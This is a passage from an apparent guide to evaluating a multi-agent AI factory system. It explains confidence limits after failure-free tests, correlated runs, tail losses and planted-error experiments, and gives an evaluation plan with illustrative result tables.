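Suppose the factory's agents complete 300 test tasks without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n successful runs is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 successful runs.

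A limit of 1 percent may not be very reassuring. A system that handles 100,000 tasks a year could still have 1,000 serious failures.

Smaller tests provide even less evidence. Chen and colleagues gave a model 10 deliberately misleading cases in which it had to choose how to handle a task. It chose correctly in all 10, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate extended down to 72 percent.

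The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If repeats of a task always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 9.5 percent. If the outcomes of repeats are only partly correlated, the limit is between 1 and 9.5 percent. The evaluator can't tell where in that range it falls, because results without any failures can't show whether failures cluster by task.

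All the runs may also use the same model. If the model has a weakness that the test tasks don't trigger, more runs on similar tasks won't reveal it. And if the provider updates the model, the earlier results apply only to the old version of the system.

Averages can hide the most serious failures. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tasks lose $100 and one loses $1 million. The average loss is about $1,100, but a test of 300 tasks has a 74 percent chance of missing the large loss and putting the average at $100. Even if the evaluator sees the large loss, the average doesn't show that one task caused nearly all the damage. Reporting the worst loss helps, as does reporting the average loss for the worst 1 percent of tasks, which is about $100,000 in this example.

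Planting faults is a more efficient way to study rare failures. Suppose a fault occurs in one task in 1,000. An evaluator can plant it in 300 runs to estimate how often it leads to a large loss. If none of those runs ends in a large loss, the upper limit is about 1 percent of the tasks where the fault occurs, or one large loss in 100,000 tasks overall. This estimate depends on knowing how often the fault occurs and doesn't cover any other fault.

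Reid and colleagues' 2025 report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between a simulation and real use. With a factor of 5, a rate of 2 percent becomes 10 percent. A rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, so after a test without failures it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement.

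### An evaluation plan for the factory

An evaluator who has finished the hazard analysis could test the five agents as follows:

| Step | What the evaluator does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives 300 different tasks to the five agents and to a single agent with the same tools and budget | 600 |
| Planted errors | Plants two sizes of error in six places, using 100 of the baseline tasks each time | 1,200 |
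| Combined stress | Tests all 16 combinations of workload, sales report, saved plans and tools on 50 tasks each | 800 |
| Follow-up | Repeats the two most damaging conditions on 300 new tasks each | 600 |

The six places are the sales report, a saved plan, and the outputs of the forecaster, buyer, planner and shipper. No other agent reads the reviewer's decisions, so the evaluator tests the reviewer by seeing which errors it approves.

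In each place, the evaluator first makes a figure 20 percent too high, which is plausible, and then ten times too high, which the agents should notice. The evaluator compares the results with the baseline run of the same task. Before starting, the evaluator writes down what counts as adoption and as a large cascade, such as an approved plan that would lose more than $100,000.

Reid and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for such a test: the total cost of a single wrong figure, and the time a human manager takes to trace the problem back to it. Some errors will never be detected, and an average over the detected ones would leave out the worst cases. The evaluator should therefore report the share detected within a fixed time.

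The results for the 20 percent error might look like this, with invented figures for three of the six places:

| | Forecaster | Buyer | Shipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptions per exposure | 220 of 340 (65%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Average number of other agents reached | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Runs with a large cascade | 12 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Errors detected within a day | 72% | 58% | 35% |
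| Average loss | $30,000 | $55,000 | $2,100 |
| Worst loss | $400,000 | $900,000 | $9,000 |

The reviewer accepts the shipper's errors most readily, and the forecaster's errors reach the most agents, but the buyer's errors cost the most. An evaluator who reported only one of the first two measures would direct attention to the wrong agent.

The difference between 12 and 20 large cascades could be due to chance, so the follow-up repeats both conditions with 300 tasks. The shipper's result of zero is also uncertain, since the true rate could be as high as 3 percent.

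These figures cover only what happens after an error, so the evaluator also has to estimate how often each agent makes one. The baseline runs give a first estimate, and records from the pilot can improve it. If the forecaster makes such an error in one task in 100 and the buyer in one in 1,000, the expected loss per task is $300 for the forecaster and $55 for the buyer. The factory should improve the forecaster first, but keep a strict limit on what the buyer can spend, because a single mistake by the buyer could cost $900,000.
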